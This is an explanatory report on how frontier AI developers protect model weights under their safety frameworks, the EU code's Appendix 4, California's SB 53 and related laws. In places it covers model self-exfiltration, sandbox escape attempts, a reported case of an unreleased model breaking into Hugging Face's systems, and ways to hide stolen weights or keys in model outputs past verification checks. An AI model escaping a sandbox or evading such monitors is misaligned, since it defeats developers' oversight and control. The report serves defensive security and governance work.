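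The levels are also recommendations for the field rather than unconditional promises. Google warns that they will work only if all frontier developers adopt them, and it repeats this warning for SL4. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the updated version. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of Google's internal bodies could halt a deployment independently of senior executives.

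### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two thresholds. A model is rated High if it would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, such as by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it would create a new kind of threat.

OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" during development for models at the High level, and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys them. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Securing the weights before launch makes sense because a thief can use a model that the company never intended to release.

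*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's critical reading of version 2, explains how the thresholds work in each area. High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, which are the only response for self-improvement. But the framework did not yet specify responses to Critical capability, so a reader can't tell how much stronger the protection of a Critical model's weights should be.

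That omission became pressing in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating at launch.

Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model that can break into another company is also a serious insider threat to its own developer, so self-exfiltration is one of the first subjects to look for in the new text. Anyone judging OpenAI's promises should check whether a new version has replaced version 2.

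AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI to discuss which attackers it does and doesn't plan to withstand, as Anthropic does. It also suggested making the weights hard to download, even for staff. The request about attackers matters more, because "appropriate" controls could mean protection against an amateur hacker or against a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those decisions. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leadership's power to override the group. That would make the safeguards harder to weaken under commercial pressure, but it wouldn't make the group independent, because its members are themselves OpenAI leaders.

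### Other developers and METR's count

Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 covered the security of model weights. The exception was the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. This count does not distinguish a detailed standard from a few general sentences. Only nine policies had capability thresholds. Cohere's and NVIDIA's covered the security of weights without them, so no threshold in either policy determines when protection should increase.

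Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon were among the eleven. The table shows how their policies worked when METR compared them.

| Developer | Main risks covered | What triggers stronger safeguards | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Moderate, high or critical risk, judged by how far the model helps someone carry out an attack | Yes |
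| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Numerical thresholds and metrics | No |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Low, medium, high or critical risk | Yes |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; automated AI research | A critical threshold for each risk | No |

xAI's numerical thresholds are the easiest for an outsider to check, provided the company publishes its scores. They also carry a risk that a model is dangerous in a way that the chosen tests miss. Microsoft uses qualitative descriptions because it considers the science of measuring these risks too immature for anything stricter, which leaves more to the judgement of its own staff.

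METR's comparison is now out of date. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's, both since replaced, and Meta and xAI updated their frameworks in the following months.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey responses up to 3 June. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded each company from A to F in each area, against an absolute standard. They chose their own weights for the indicators and explained their grades in writing. The published results average the experts' scores.

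The Future of Life Institute graded developers' safety frameworks, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C-, xAI a D, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework, and it urged Mistral to publish a full one.

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a dangerous limit. METR had found conditions for halting development in all four companies' policies only months earlier. The institute also complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority.

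These grades are weak evidence of how well companies protect their model weights. The framework area's four indicators cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, and none is specifically about theft. A company with an excellent document could score well even if its servers were badly protected, and Mistral's failing grade doesn't show that its weights are easy to steal. The evidence also predates version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's announcements in August. The index is most useful as a record of companies' promises, especially of how readily four leading companies have changed them.

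### Whether developers plan for theft by states

Critics say frontier companies build technology that states want to steal but don't commit to protecting it from them. The published texts largely support this criticism. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't cover state operations aimed at the company. Google recommends SL2+ for a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, while acknowledging that well-resourced states might want it. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires "appropriate" security for models with High capability but doesn't tie this to a RAND security level. AI Lab Watch asked OpenAI to aim to at least have the option of extreme security (SL5) and to publish a plan for getting there.

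The companies' main reply is that expensive security at one firm achieves little if its rivals remain exposed. A hypothetical example shows why this is a serious argument. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and a state attacks each with an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that it steals at least one model is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5%, the state's chance falls only to 1 − (0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 76%. If all three do the same, it falls to about 14%.

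The reply works less well for a company with the best model. If the first developer is a year ahead of the others, its spending cuts the chance that the state gets the leading model from 50% to 5%, whatever the others do. The reply also fails for tampering. A state that secretly alters one company's model harms that company's customers, and weak security at other companies is no reason to leave them exposed. Every developer also has rivals, so all of them can use the same reply to justify waiting.

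Anthropic's policy partly answers these objections. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall protection if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made a convincing safety case. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation has arisen, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know.

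The company has also done practical work on defending against the strongest attackers. In February 2026 it set a goal of starting ambitious security research, and by April it had chosen two projects. One was a small-scale trial of running its main work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the outside. The other was a way to prove that a given answer came from a particular set of weights, which would help detect a model that someone had secretly replaced or altered.

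Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that in May the company moved the deadline for the first stage of the security trial from 15 May to 30 September, so that it could put more effort into strengthening its existing defences. It was also sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it was more positive, having built prototype environments and begun introducing some of the necessary controls, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments soon. But it had not focused on the matching physical security, which had been part of the original goal.

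The work on verifying answers produced a working prototype. During this work, Anthropic began signing all the internal text passing to and from its models and found one harmless fault. Signing helps against tampering but wouldn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

The projects in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) are public goals, not hard commitments, and the company grades its own progress. By 1 January 2027, it aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. By 1 July 2027, it aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. In October it added goals for securing data centres physically and for securing the machines it runs directly. The public version of the roadmap leaves out some details, partly to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders will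 therefore know whether Anthropic believes it has met its goals, but probably not which attackers the improvements would stop.

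## Selecting controls that satisfy the EU code and the other regimes

The US state laws name no security controls, and most developers' frameworks describe theirs in broad terms. Appendix 4 of the EU code is more specific. It sets 25 objectives in five groups and lists at least one control for each. For example, one objective is to keep intruders away from weights in temporary storage, and the listed control is to decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power is cut.

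Measure 6.2 commits signatories to these controls as a minimum. The controls must also meet the Security Goal, so a company could implement every control in the appendix and still fall short if the attackers its goal covers could get past them.

### General network security

Attackers usually break in somewhere else before they reach the server that holds the weights. In Anthropic's model of a theft, the attacker first gets in, for example by phishing an employee or corrupting a software library, then gains wider access and finally removes the weights. The code's general controls mostly address the first step.

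Signatories must use multi-factor authentication and strong passwords, restrict account and device sharing, and keep guests on a separate network. The code also lists 802.1X, a standard that requires devices to identify themselves before joining a network, and zero trust architecture, which checks every request, including those from inside the company. Email filters reduce phishing, and regular updates close known software flaws.

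A company can follow the wording of some of these controls and still be poorly protected. The code doesn't specify a type of multi-factor authentication, so a company could choose one-time passcodes, which an attacker can capture with a fake login page and use within seconds. The NSA's guidance recommends phishing-resistant logins, which prevent this. For removable media, the code lists only "policies", which won't physically stop anyone from plugging in a drive. It also sets no deadline for "regular" updates, and a monthly cycle looks slow now that AI has made break-ins so much easier.

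A security team can easily detect these weaknesses by sending staff a fake phishing email, plugging an unapproved drive into a company laptop, and counting the days between a fix's release and its installation on the last machine.

### Weights in storage and in use

The second group starts with a secure internal registry of every device and location that stores the weights. A large developer may have copies in training clusters, backups, test servers and several cloud companies' data centres, and a thief will look for the least protected one. The registry goes out of date if an engineer makes a temporary copy for an experiment and forgets it. Regular scans for very large files will find such copies. The registry also needs strong protection, since an intruder could use it to locate the weights.

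Signatories must control access on every device that stores model weights and raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device the company doesn't manage. The alert can prevent theft only if someone acts on it before the copying finishes. A company can test this by copying a dummy file the size of the weights to such a device and timing the response.

The code also requires encryption with at least 256-bit security during transport and storage. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to guess, so a thief will look for the key or a decrypted copy instead. The code therefore lists a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that holds keys for the computer it belongs to, so an encrypted disk should be unreadable if moved to another computer. This protection fails if there is a second copy of the key in a backup or settings file, or if an intruder controls a program allowed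 to use the chip to decrypt the weights. Requests for the key from unfamiliar programs or at unusual hours are a warning sign.

Running the model requires decrypting its weights, which the EU code allows only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory. A server that crashes may save the contents of its memory to disk, which would defeat the control. Engineers can check for this by crashing a test server and searching its disks for decrypted weights.

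Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. It usually works in four steps:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypts its memory so that the server's operating system and administrators can't read it.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement of which software is running in that area. This is called attestation.
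3. A separate key service compares the statement with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there.

A cloud company's administrator could then control the server without being able to read the weights. But the approved software could still have a flaw that leaks them. An Anthropic whitepaper on this kind of system includes the environment where engineers build the protected software among the system's main components, and considers the new risks the system introduces. An attacker who corrupted that environment might get malicious software onto the approved list. More simply, the key service might log a mismatch but release the key anyway. To test for this, a team can run slightly altered software and confirm that the service refuses to release the key.

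Some chips do not support this method. The newsletter writer elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reported that Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support it, and noted that leading developers increasingly spread their work over several kinds of chip and several clouds. Protecting the weights on one kind of chip achieves little if a thief can steal an unprotected copy from another.

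The last objective for stored weights is to limit entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to staff who need to be there. The signatory must also arrange regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. If a cloud company owns the building, the developer will need these rules in its contract and should ask for the entry logs, which may show visits by people with no work there.

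### Hardened interfaces

Many programs and people can reach the weights without opening the stored file, through software such as the system that answers customers or a tool researchers use to study the model. The code requires explicit authorisation for each program and person, enforced with multi-factor authentication. Signatories must check these authorisations at least every six months.

In a typical access review, someone responsible for each system goes through the list of people with access, confirms who still needs it and removes everyone else. With six months between reviews, an engineer who changes teams the day after one could keep access until the next, which is long enough to steal a model. It's safer to end access automatically when someone changes jobs, or to let each permission expire after a short time, as Anthropic does. Reviews also fail when managers approve every name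 without looking. If several reviews in a row remove nobody, or the list includes accounts that nobody has used for months, the reviews probably aren't working.

The security team must check for flaws and leaks in software that can access the weights. Under the EU code, automated review can replace this check if it is at least as strict as the strictest automated review the company uses for other sensitive code. A company whose other automated reviews are poor could therefore meet the standard with another poor one. A good test is to plant a known flaw in a copy of the software and see whether the review finds it.

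The two remaining objectives are to limit how much data leaves through these interfaces and how many people can bypass them. The second limit needs particular attention during outages, when engineers may get emergency access that nobody later revokes.

### Insider threats

Signatories must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control access to them. The checks cover people who can alter weights as well as those who can read them, and may also cover outside testers. The code requires signatories to give independent evaluators adequate access, which can include a version of the model with few safeguards, but this requirement doesn't override the background check rule.

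A background check covers a person's past, so it can miss an employee whom a criminal or a foreign intelligence service recruits later. Training staff to recognise and report suspicious approaches helps with this. If nobody ever reports one, staff may not know how or may be afraid to.

For self-exfiltration, the code lists sandboxes, which are isolated environments such as virtual machines that limit what a model can reach. A sandbox often fails because someone has left it a network connection or a working password. A company can put decoy passwords outside the sandbox and raise an alarm if anyone, human or model, uses one. The company should also record failed escape attempts, since repeated attempts by a model are a warning even if the sandbox holds.

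The last control in this group is to check training data for signs of tampering. This might catch examples planted to give the model a hidden flaw, but it won't catch edits to the finished weights.

Appendix 4 doesn't require two people to approve access to the weights, although the NSA's guidance and Anthropic's ASL-3 controls both do. This gap is surprising because background checks and training offer little protection against a senior researcher with authorised access. A signatory will probably need two-person approval, or an equally strong control, to meet the insider part of its Security Goal.

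### Assurance

The fifth group is meant to show that the other controls work. It includes independent external reviews, red-teaming (hiring people to attack the company's systems), bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), integrity tests for staff, and a secure channel through which third parties can report problems. Under this group, signatories must also install monitoring tools on all networks and devices, and have a security team that watches the alerts and handles breaches.

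The EU code requires an external review only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company judges its own expertise. Signatories must give the AI Office any available reports from such reviews. Companies have good reason to bring in outsiders even when the code doesn't require it, because third-party audits of Anthropic's initial ASL-3 design led to important suggestions for improving the controls.

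A red-team test can be much weaker than the attack it is meant to simulate. The outside attacker in the EU code is a team of roughly ten professionals working for several months, or 30 person-months if "several" means three. Three testers working for two weeks put in about 1.5 person-months, a twentieth as much. If they fail to get in, the company learns little about whether it meets its Security Goal. It would learn more by giving the testers AI tools and a head start, such as an ordinary employee's login. A separate test should start with a senior researcher's access.

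A bug bounty covers only systems that the public can reach, so it reveals little about the security of internal storage. The code doesn't specify what integrity testing for staff involves. A company might, for instance, have someone pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for confidential files, although employment law may restrict such tests.

### Where the provider can choose

The EU code (Samwald et al.) lets signatories replace a listed control, apply some controls only "as appropriate", and phase controls in as models become more capable.

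A signatory may replace a control listed in the code with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the choice in its Model Report. A company that follows the NSA's advice and keeps its keys in a hardware security module, rather than using the TPM that the code lists, can easily defend the substitution because the protection is at least comparable. Alternatives that achieve equal or better security more efficiently are welcome under the code's recitals.

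A replacement control may achieve only part of the objective. For example, a company might put its servers in a locked, isolated room instead of using confidential computing. This would keep out thieves, but an administrator with a key to the room could still read the weights. To find such gaps, the company can list every attack the original control would stop and test the replacement against each one.

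The phrase **"as appropriate"** qualifies five of the controls: encryption in transport and storage, confidential computing, external reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties. It's confusing for encryption, because the same clause requires weights to be "always" encrypted. The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a signatory can't skip a necessary control just because it is expensive.

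For confidential computing, the phrase limits when the control applies but leaves the objective unchanged. A company whose chips don't support the method still has to prevent unauthorised access to weights in use, perhaps by isolating the servers and requiring two people for all administrative work. A temporary exemption risks becoming permanent. If it has no written reason or expiry date, or stays in place after the hardware changes, probably nobody is reviewing it.

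**Staging.** Phasing in controls lets a company avoid paying for its strongest security while a model is still weak. But a model's abilities can improve faster than a company can rebuild a data centre, and stronger security can't bring back weights that someone has already stolen. Under the code, a signatory's framework must describe the safeguards needed at each level of risk and estimate when its models will reach the next level. The company can work backwards from that estimate to decide when to start building, so that the matching controls are in service before a test shows that a model has reached that level.

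### What the regimes share

The table compares the code's 25 objectives with the other regimes. For California's SB 53, the law firm Mayer Brown's (2025) list of framework topics includes securing unreleased weights against internal and external parties, using third parties to assess safeguards, and responding to critical safety incidents. "Topic" marks an objective that concerns one of these subjects or the weights directly. The last column uses Anthropic's ASL-3 report, except where the column names Google. That report lists only some of the company's controls, so "no" means the control isn't listed, though the company may still use it.

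| Objective in the EU code | SB 53 | NSA guidance, 2024 | Developers' published controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General security** | | | |
| Prevent unauthorised network access | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce social engineering | No | Yes | Partly |
| Reduce malware and misuse of portable devices | No | Partly | Partly |
| Reduce exploitation of software flaws | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Stored weights** | | | |
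| Account for every copy | Topic | No | Partly |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Topic | Partly | Yes |
| Protect weights in transport and storage | Topic | Yes | Yes |
| Protect weights in temporary storage | Topic | Partly | No |
| Protect weights in use | Topic | Partly | Partly |
| Prevent unauthorised physical access | Topic | No | Partly |
| **Interfaces** | | | |
| Prevent unnecessary access | Topic | Yes | Yes |
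| Find flaws and leaks in the software | Topic | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce exfiltration of weights | Topic | Yes | Yes |
| Limit the people with direct access | Topic | Yes | Yes |
| **Insiders** | | | |
| Vet people who may get access | Topic | No | Yes (Google) |
| Make staff aware of insider threats | No | Partly | No |
| Reduce self-exfiltration | Topic | Partly | Partly |
| Reduce sabotage of training and use | Topic | Yes | Partly |
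| **Assurance** | | | |
| Get outside validation if expertise is lacking | Topic | Yes | Yes |
| Test network and physical access | No | Partly | Yes |
| Test public-facing software | No | Partly | Yes |
| Test defences against insiders | No | No | No |
| Let third parties report problems | No | No | Yes |
| Detect suspicious activity | Topic | Yes | Yes |
| Respond to it quickly | Topic | Yes | Yes |

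Eight objectives have a "topic" and two full matches. Together they form a common core of encrypting the weights, limiting access to a few people and programs, reviewing the software that handles the weights, restricting outbound data, bringing in outside testers, and detecting and responding to intruders. Ordinary network security belongs with these in practice, since the NSA and Anthropic both include it and a Californian framework would hardly be credible without it.

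The code requires a complete registry of copies, an access review at least every six months and integrity tests for staff, none of which appears in the NSA's guidance or Anthropic's report. A company that has followed American guidance until now should check for these gaps first.

The code also leaves out several useful controls. It omits two-person approval and has no objective for supply chains. Anthropic buys hardware from vetted vendors, scans outside software components and verifies signatures when it builds its own software. Under NSA guidance, operators should secure the supply chain for outside models and data, and irretrievably delete models and keys when a process no longer requires them. The code also has no direct equivalent to Anthropic's decoys or its list of permitted software.

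For a company under both EU and Californian law, the most important difference is in how the two treat tampering. SB 53 covers unauthorised modification of weights, but the only specific control against sabotage in the EU code's Appendix 4 is the check on training data. The NSA's measures against tampering would fill this gap at little cost and also support the code's own objective of reducing sabotage of a model's use.

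### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

The code mentions output rate limiting as a way to reduce theft through interfaces, and Anthropic already limits outgoing data. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes an extreme version, in which the cap on total data leaving a company's servers is so tight that an intruder with full control of the servers still couldn't get the weights out.

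A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up 8×10^12 bits. Copying it at 10 megabits per second takes 8×10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 100 kilobits per second it takes a hundred times as long, about 2.5 years, by which time the model may no longer be worth stealing.

A slower theft also gives defenders more chances to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that lasts *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a theft at 10 megabits per second succeeds about 91% of the time, and one at 100 kilobits per second succeeds less than 0.01% of the time.

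This calculation leaves out compression. Most compression methods have to produce a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can shrink the weights much further and repair the damage later with extra training. Brown and colleagues reduced a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight. After repair with about 0.01% as much data as the original training used, its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. Their measurements on a larger model, Llama-3-70B, suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be possible. However, this estimate is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and a thief might end up with a much worse model.

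| Bits per weight | 10 megabits per second | 100 kilobits per second | Thief's success at the slower rate, if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no further compression) | 9.3 days | 2.5 years | Below 0.01% |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 1.3 days | 133 days | 26% |
| 0.1 (speculative) | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 89% |

Compression can therefore undo much of the benefit of a strict limit, so a developer should set its limit on the assumption that a thief will compress the weights. For example, to ensure that stealing a copy compressed to 1.15 bits per weight takes at least 90 days, the developer would have to cap the total transfer rate at about 150 kilobits per second.

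The calculation also assumes a single channel. If the company applies the limit of 100 kilobits per second to each server separately, a thief who controls 10,000 servers can send a different piece from each and finish in a little over two hours, even without compression. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of the protected area.

Limits on outgoing data also restrict what customers can receive. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives 5,000 words a day, or about 240,000 bits at six bytes per word, so a limit of 100 kilobits per second would serve only about 36,000 users. A popular service needs a far higher limit, so very strict limits make more sense around storage and research systems, where less data has to leave. Even there, the company sometimes needs a fast route for moving a whole model to a new data centre, and an attacker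 will look for that route. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

On customer-facing servers, a thief can hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers by subtly changing their wording. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate, trusted server. A model chooses its words partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same seed, the trusted server can work out which words the model would very probably have chosen without tampering, and flag answers that differ too much. Small differences between computers prevent a perfect match, which leaves the thief some room to hide data.

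In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, this method cut the data a thief could hide by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends about a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the weights from 8 bits each to 1.15 would cut that to about 29 days.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) improves the method by letting a company check after every answer while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm below a set level. The improved method quickly caught thieves who didn't know the seed, but some who did know it escaped detection over 250 answers by hiding only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. Stealing a trillion weights at that rate would be very slow, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key at 0.03 bits per token would take only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers. A thief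 who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it, which is a strong reason to keep keys in hardware that never releases them.

Limits on outgoing data do not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte. Preventing that requires physical controls and blocked ports. The limits also do not protect algorithmic insights, which take up far less data than weights.

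If someone steals a model's weights, a watermark hidden in them can help show where the stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues found this cheap and reasonably robust, and preferred it to two other defences they tested: making weights harder to compress and harder for an intruder to find. A watermark doesn't prevent theft, so under the code it can supplement a preventive control but not replace one.

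RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a much stricter design for companies that want to stop the most capable states. It divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. RAND thinks developers could build such SL5 centres today with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach that level. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them impractical for most commercial services, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

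## Showing regulators and the public that the security is adequate

Outsiders can't see most of the controls that protect a model's weights, so they depend on what the developer tells them. Under the EU code, a signatory gives the AI Office a detailed account in confidence, and the public gets a summary at most. California's SB 53 makes the developer publish its framework, but no state official automatically receives a fuller version.

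### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, and the same deadline applies to every update. The framework describes the company's processes only at a high level. Details about a particular model belong in the Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. Under Measure 7.3, its security part must cover:

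- the Security Goal
- all the security measures the company has implemented
- how those measures meet the goal
- a justification for replacing any control listed in Appendix 4

The third item is the hardest to write well. An answer that follows a route the attackers in the Security Goal might take is stronger than one that only lists the controls and cites SL3. For example, the attackers might phish an engineer, use the engineer's account to request the weights and then try to copy them out. The company could report that its logins withstood a simulated phishing campaign, that the system refused a test request with only one approval, and that the security team stopped a dummy transfer before it finished. If each result has a date, the AI Office can tell whether the test came before or after the last big change to the system.

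The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and which security measures it intends to add. A company that expects its model to become much better at hacking but plans no new protection will probably face questions.

Measure 7.4 also requires signatories to share any available reports from independent external security reviews. Samwald and colleagues define an independent reviewer as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A testing firm that earns most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that definition. Signatories have to share the reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict contract with the reviewer could keep a damaging report from the AI Office. A company that wants the AI Office to trust its reviews should include permission to share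 them in the contract.

A model can be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learns how the company protects its weights. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days after the deadline and send an interim report in the meantime. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to include the security description from Measure 7.3.

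For its most capable models, a signatory must normally update the report at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting on the world haven't changed. That exemption suits safety better than security, because an unchanged model may still need better protection if attackers improve. Another rule partly fills this gap: the signatory must state in the report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, and update the report if one of them occurs. A careful signatory could include the condition "an AI model breaks into a hardened network unaided for under $1,000". The Zero Energy results would then have required an update.

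### What the public sees

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their security or expose sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must include a high-level description of the security measures, but it need not include the Security Goal.

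California requires the framework to be public. *California SB 53*, in AGORA's copy, lets a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the redacted text for five years. The redaction rules slightly favour vague documents, because they require a company to tell readers if it has redacted the exact limit on its outgoing data, but not to explain why its framework never mentions a limit.

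The table compares what each audience is entitled to see.

| Information | AI Office | Public, under the EU code | Public, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Complete and unredacted | Summary, where necessary | Framework, apart from permitted redactions |
| Attackers the security should stop | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Controls on weights | All of them | High-level description | The developer's approach to securing unreleased weights |
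| How the controls meet the goal | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Outside security reviews | Available reports, subject to confidentiality | Not required | The developer's approach to using third parties |
| Changes to the framework | Within five business days of approval, with a changelog | Updated summary, where necessary | Within 30 days and with a justification, if material |

The AI Office could therefore learn of a weaker security promise about three weeks before Californians do. But the Californian rule requires developers to explain every material change publicly, which the EU code may not. In its post on complying with SB 53, Anthropic welcomed the law partly because developers can no longer abandon such commitments quietly.

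A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. If the framework promises a security test before each launch, every report should mention the test.

A model that its developer uses only internally doesn't need a transparency report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They may contain some of the most relevant evidence on self-exfiltration, since a developer often runs its strongest model internally before anyone else can use it.

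### Liability for false statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Both rules apply beyond compliance documents, so a misleading statement in a blog post or an interview could break them.

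An exception covers statements that a developer made in good faith and that were also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a security chief announces that nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval, and believes it, but a forgotten research server lets engineers in alone. The statement was probably reasonable if a competent team had searched for such servers a month earlier and missed this one, but probably not if nobody had checked for two years. Regular testing therefore gives a company a legal defence as well as better security.

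The rule is much easier to apply to a precise statement such as "two people approve every request" than to "we take security seriously", which hardly any discovery about a company's servers would disprove. The Attorney General also has to find out about a false statement before acting on it, most likely from someone inside the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the law bars retaliation against employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks.

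New York's amended law follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so a framework published in California can also be used there if it has the detail New York requires.

### One document for Brussels and California

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how little the public learns under the two disclosure duties. It serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow this published document, while the EU's AI Office can read the fuller text it summarizes. California's Attorney General therefore cannot enforce, as part of the published framework, any stricter promise that appears only in the fuller text.

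The security section is clearly based on the EU code. It groups its controls under weight protection, hardened interfaces, insider threats and security assurance, four of the five groups in the code's Appendix 4. The document therefore makes control categories chosen by European drafters part of a promise enforceable in California.

| What OpenAI discloses | What it leaves out | What an outsider could check |
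|---|---|---|
| Encryption of weights in storage and in transit | Who holds the keys, and how weights are protected in use | Nothing directly |
| Multi-factor authentication, multi-party approval and detailed logs for access to weights | The number of approvers and any exceptions | Nothing directly |
| Limits on interface traffic and "regular review" of access | The limits and the time between reviews | Nothing directly |
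| Staff screening, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default | Who can change the default | Nothing directly |
| ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits | Which systems they cover | The certificate's scope and date, and perhaps the audit report on request |
| Programmes for reporting security flaws | How fast the company fixes them | Whether the programmes exist and respond |

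The document doesn't specify an attacker or a RAND level. It also doesn't say whether "regular" means at least every six months, the frequency the code requires for access reviews.

The two outside checks, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, are useful but narrow. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate covers only the parts of the company within its stated scope. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an accountant tests whether the company's controls worked over a period, usually several months. Neither is designed to show that skilled attackers would fail to steal a model. Anyone relying on them should first check whether they cover the research clusters that hold the newest weights.

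Anthropic also uses one compliance document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements". Its Transparency Hub describes two-party controls on its models, with multi-factor authentication and a check on each user's access. Anthropic says that independent assessors evaluate its security, and it offers their attestations through an online Trust Center. It also says that vendors hosting its data or infrastructure must undergo independent security audits. These claims are about as hard to check from outside as OpenAI's. Anthropic's ASL-3 report is more informative because it lists the attackers that the standard doesn't cover. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 required Anthropic to publish that list.

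Such vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for readers to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median. The scores cover whole frameworks, not just the security of model weights, but they suggest that developers could disclose far more using existing practices.

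### Illinois's independent audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. Latham & Watkins found no equivalent requirement in California or New York. The Future of Privacy Forum traces California's SB 53 to SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required annual audits. The governor vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature left the audits out of SB 53, which became law.

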